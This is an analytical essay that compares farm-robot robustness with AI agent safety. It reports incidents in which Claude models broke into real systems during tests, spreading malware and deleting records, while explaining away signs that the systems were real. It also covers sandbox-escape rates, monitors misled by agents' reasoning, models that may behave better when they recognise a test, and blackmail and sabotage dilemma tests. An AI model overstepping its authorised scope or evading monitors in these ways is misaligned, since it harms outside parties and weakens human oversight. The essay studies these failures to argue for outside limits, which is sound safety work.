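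In undisturbed tests, the policies succeeded between 64% and 98.5% of the time. Changes made before the task began lowered success by 25 to 42 percentage points, and changes made during the task lowered it by 17 to 33. Some policies still made a grasping motion after the researchers had taken the object away. The researchers don't conclude from this that the policies had memorised their movements, but the behaviour resembles that of the PlantVillage classifiers, which could identify a disease from the background.

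Changes did much more damage in combination. One policy, π0.5, succeeded 70.0% of the time under one change and 92.5% under another. If the two changes caused failures independently, it would have succeeded about 65% of the time under both, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time. Four other policies did about as badly. Soil, light and growth stage all differ at once on a new farm, so a company that tests one change at a time could badly overestimate how well its robot will work there.

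Extra training with five kinds of change raised π0.5's average success from 47.9% to 70.1% on tasks left out of that training. Success rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with an obstacle in the arm's path, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with an altered camera.

Losses from distribution shift can be modest when the training data vary in the right way. *HABIT* (Song, Jeong et al., 2026) trained robot arms to work beside people and varied the people's clothes and builds. Success over six tasks fell from 75.8% to 65.0% when the person wore colours missing from the training data, and to 64.2% with unfamiliar people. Each figure comes from 120 trials, so chance could explain much of the drop. Most of the additional mistakes were in handling objects. The robot still gave way to people, but it misread pointing gestures more often. The table and the robot stayed the same throughout, so the results don't show how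 well the robot would work in a new place.

A company can also keep its machines out of conditions they handle badly, though this doesn't make them any better at handling unfamiliar cases. If driverless cars often entered construction closures on freeways, for example, their operator could take them off freeways, much as Deere offered its driverless tractor only for Midwestern corn and soybean fields.

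### Warning signals in robots

A robot could tolerate many errors if it could detect when to stop. In *FARM*, Pei, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that uses a robot model's internal state to predict whether the current attempt will fail. The table shows how often the monitor ranked a failed attempt as riskier than a successful one, where guessing would score 50%.

| Where the team tested the monitor | Correct rankings |
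|---|---|
| Tasks from its training, in simulation | 83.6% |
| New tasks, in simulation | 64.9% |
| A different robot, real recordings | 51.6% |
| The same robot, after training on labelled attempts from it | 75.8% |

The monitor was almost useless on the new robot until someone labelled that robot's successes and failures. This matches the farm calibration results, where a network's confidence became much less accurate in a new maize field.

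*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) measured how far a policy's internal state was from the states in successful runs, and paused the robot when the distance grew too large. Near the edge of a real arm's reach, the ordinary policy triggered the arm's protective stop in all 20 trials. With the monitor, it did so in four, and in the other 16 the monitor paused the robot before the protective stop was triggered. Pausing protects the arm but doesn't complete the task. In simulation, the monitor ranked failures correctly 98% of the time on one group of familiar tasks but only 56% of the time on another.

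Pausing can also help a robot complete a task after conditions change. When *LIBERO-Pro2.0* paused five policies after a mid-task change, four of them recovered to within 4 points of their undisturbed success rates. The fifth had a success rate 16 points lower than if it had continued without pausing. The researchers had made the changes themselves, so the experiment didn't require the robots to notice them.

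### Claude's break-ins during tests

Software agents provide the most serious evidence. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic found four incidents in which versions of its model Claude broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's models had also reached real systems during safety testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

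The fullest account is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026. In each test, Claude had to find secret information hidden on a fictional target's computer. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic builds into its products.

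| Model | What its written reasoning stated | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a company's database |
| Internal research model | The internet was a replica, then that it was real | Entered an unrelated system, then stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company and part of the exercise | Copied user data and deleted records |
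| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | The machines belonged to the exercise | Broke into outside systems |

The open internet connection was a distribution shift. Many of Claude's training tasks are simulated, and Anthropic suggests that this may bias its models towards concluding that an unclear situation is simulated too. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 training environments are simulated, and a model then receives evidence that is 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the model relies on the proportions from its training, the odds that the internet is real are 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%. On this account, the error comes from label shift, because the model interprets the evidence correctly but starts from the wrong proportions.

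Even a 9% chance that the company was real should have been enough to stop. If attacking a real company is 100 times as harmful as giving up on the exercise, then the expected harm of attacking at those odds is nine times that of giving up.

A wrong starting assumption also can't explain all of Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic reran the model from points in the original record after adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that received the same computer outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. So Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence, unlike a beet detector that has never learned to recognise thistles, but in the middle of its task it mostly explained the evidence away.

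Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and it uses "recklessness" for the willingness to risk harm to complete a task. At first, in July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models' reasoning had repeatedly referred to a simulation. It now says it relied too heavily on the models' own statements.

The case of Opus 4.7 is closer to concept shift. The model correctly identified a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, but wrongly assumed it had permission to attack that company. A weeding robot has the same problem with a potato plant, because a close-up image can't show whether the farmer planted it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

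Such failures can also happen when the connection is deliberate. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had intentionally given the model internet access.

### What the tests before release missed

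Anthropic saw no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its checks before release. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and that could not be solved within its permitted scope.

A large number of ordinary tests might not have revealed the problem either. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a company that ran 3,000 such tests would have an 88% chance of finding no incidents. The true rate may be higher, because the review missed the records that contained the fourth incident.

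Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that reproduced the critical conditions. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The rate is probably inflated, because a second AI system adapted each scenario to provoke bad behaviour. Still, the contrast with the low average rate resembles the earlier example of the tractor that fails to detect people only when they crouch in tall weeds. A low average is a poor guide to how a system will behave in a deployment where the rare condition is common.

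Anthropic also tested whether models would try to break out of a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, during ordinary software and data work. The two tests rank the models differently:

| Model | Severely harmful action in the cybersecurity exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
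| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A developer that ran only the sandbox test would conclude that Mythos 5.1 never oversteps its limits. The obstacle detectors for the Grillon rover also ranked differently in rapeseed than in maize.

Tests of agents have a further weakness that field trials of a sprayer don't, because a sprayer treats the same potatoes whether or not an expert walks behind it. Whenever a model did severe harm in the simulated exercise, its reasoning correctly described the situation as fake in some way, so the test can't show how often the model would do the same harm in a real situation. Anthropic also warns that models may recognise a test and behave better during it.

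### Monitors and the people behind them

Developers can use a second model to monitor an agent instead of relying on the agent's own doubts, but the monitor can make the same mistake as the agent. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which reviews records after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions because it accepted the agent's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

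Another of Anthropic's systems checks each action before an agent carries it out. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The research model's attack looked much like a normal exercise, which the checker's instructions allow. Anthropic reports that its newest monitors, which can halt a run immediately, reliably catch all the behaviours in these incidents. It built them recently to detect sandbox escapes, so this result doesn't show how well they would catch a different kind of failure.

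People can't replace these monitors by reading everything. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity, and software selected 9.2 million of them for closer review. At five minutes each, a person would need about 767,000 hours to review them, or more than 380 years of full-time work. Anthropic used Claude instead. Live supervision would also be hard, because each run in the four incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

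These numbers come from a search of old records and don't show how many agents one person can supervise. Working that out requires knowing how often an agent needs help and how long each case takes, as it does for maize robots. Agents have the advantage that many of them can wait for an answer without blocking a row or a road. But one changed website or faulty update can affect thousands of copies of the same agent at once, much as the San Francisco power cut affected Waymo's cars.

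### Training on cases like the test

Once a test has exposed a failure, the obvious remedy is to train the model on similar cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, examined how far that helps. They used three fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average. The team then trained versions of it on different data, measured here in tokens, which are pieces of words:

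| Added training data | Amount | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind, with the AI's ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same kind, with reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Conversations advising people about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

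Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved the test score but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Training on the advice conversations improved both. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test can be risky because the test may stop revealing misbehaviour while much of it remains. Near-duplicate leaf images in PlantVillage similarly inflated a maize classifier's score.

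But the result for advice conversations has no close parallel on farms, where the most useful extra data usually came from the target field itself. These conversations were much less like the test than the dilemmas were, yet they worked just as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. Kutasov and colleagues think the conversations taught the model why some actions are better than others. A plant detector doesn't learn reasons, so an agent may be able to generalise in a way that a detector can't.

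The team had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so the subject of the conversations wasn't enough by itself.

We also can't tell what a model has learned from its good behaviour in training alone. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on different documents about their intended values, then gave both the same training in how to behave. The models adopted different values in new situations. Similarly, two plant classifiers can agree on every training image even though one relies on the leaf and the other on the background.

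*Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum essay, proposes training on a wider range of decisions, including whether to evade human control, and in a wider range of contexts. It also warns that such training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system, a risk with no equivalent on farms.

### Where the comparison fails

Some differences make agents safer than the farm results suggest. An agent can investigate an unfamiliar situation, while a weed detector can only assign it a score. Anthropic's research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and reached the right answer. An operator can also change an agent's behaviour with a sentence, just as the clues about authorisation changed Opus 4.7's.

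Reasoning is an unreliable safeguard, though. When Anthropic reran the research model from the point where it had stopped its attack, the model stopped again only about 5.5% of the time, so anyone who saw only the original run would have trusted it far too much.

Other differences make agents more dangerous than farm robots. People don't usually try to fool a weeding robot, but agents read web pages and messages from strangers who may want them to fail. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes attacks on robots through camera images, written instructions and the robot's readings of its own position. An attacker can also tamper with the training data. A low average error rate offers little protection against someone who searches for the inputs that cause errors.

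A weeder also has a short list of possible actions. The rule for when to kill, leave or ask about a plant works because someone can assign a penalty to each action. A software agent can write almost any command, so nobody can list its options in advance. Some of those commands also change what it can do next. The Wageningen sprayer altered its own field by leaving half-dead potatoes behind, but it didn't encounter them until a week later. Once outside systems had installed Mythos 5's software, the model could use what it found on those systems to enter a database it couldn't have reached before.

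Stopping is usually harmless in a beet field, so a tractor maker can often just have the machine brake. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them unusable, and one that controls a payment system may block payments that people depend on if it stops. Developers therefore have to design a safe stopping point for each such task.

The most important difference is that an AI agent's goals can lead it to act badly even when it recognises its situation. Steady lighting, adaptation and calibrated confidence help only with recognition. In the blackmail test, the model can identify blackmail as unethical and still choose it. Anthropic has also published case studies of agents that acted on motives of their own against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or steer a human colleague. The four break-ins weren't failures of recognition alone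 either, but they were less extreme. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide anything.

The premises therefore hold for agents to different degrees. There is strong evidence that agents meet conditions their training didn't cover and that tests can miss the resulting failures. Warning signals also fail, sometimes because the agent's own reasoning distorts them. The evidence on human supervision is weaker because it comes from searches of records rather than from people supervising agents at work. The conclusion that agents need outside limits is stronger than the farm analogy behind it, because it also applies when agents pursue the wrong goals, a problem that farm robots hardly illustrate.

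### Are farms a useful test bed?

Farms are a good place to study recognition, monitoring and supervision. Researchers can measure whether a warning signal still works in a new season, how many kinds of field the training data must include, and how long robots wait for help when a storm affects all of them. They can also measure the damage by counting dead beets. These results should carry over better to other machines that see and move than to software agents.

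A weeder that passes every such test provides no evidence about whether an AI agent will respect a boundary that prevents it from finishing its task, because most of today's farm robots can't plan a way around one.

Robots that run on general-purpose models could fill part of this gap. Researchers might tell one to clear every weed from a plot without crossing a line that runs through it, then count how often it crosses. Simulated tests of this kind are much cheaper, but a model could correctly conclude that a simulated computer network is fake, and a real field avoids that problem. If nobody was nearby and a physical barrier backed up the line, the worst outcome would be some damaged beets.

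### Rules for deploying agents

Whoever deploys an agent should state what it may access and enforce that limit outside the model. A See & Spray operator tells the machine which crop is in the field, because the camera can't determine this, and the bumpers on a GUSS sprayer stop it even if its software has missed an obstacle. In Anthropic's four incidents, none of the instructions stated which systems were in scope. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

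Cutting off an agent's internet access is sensible during testing, but many agents need the internet to do their jobs. For those agents, the operator has to restrict which sites and accounts they can use and which actions they can take.

Before release, developers should test agents in several different settings, including tasks with no permitted solution, and report the worst result alongside the average. The BASF network's overall score did not show how badly it did in the United States, and a sandbox test alone would not reveal Mythos 5.1's behaviour in the cybersecurity exercise. Developers should also keep some of these tests out of training permanently. Otherwise, as with the duplicated maize leaves, a good score no longer shows how the agent will behave elsewhere.

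Developers should test separately whether an agent can stop. A maize robot can halt, but someone may have to walk into the field to restart it, so its maker has an incentive to find out how often that happens. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task when its target became inaccessible, and tried seven more times later. With no working way to abort, it carried on and broke into other companies' systems. An agent should always have an action that ends the task and alerts a person.

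Monitors need evidence that the agent didn't write, just as a tractor's near-miss recorder shouldn't rely on the detector it checks. Anthropic's monitor caught far more once it stopped reading Mythos 5's explanations. The agent's reasoning is still worth keeping for a separate check, because the monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused.

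Finally, developers should be careful about rewarding agents for asking less. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on impossible tasks and rewarded for accepting failure. The other was not, and it was also penalised for unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, its safety scores were only slightly worse, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the impossible tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more training on such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

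The two versions differed in more than one way, so the penalty for questions may not have caused any harm. Still, the decision resembles that of a farmer who chooses See & Spray's lowest sensitivity after one season. That setting looked best on cost and yield, but the weeds multiplied over the following years.
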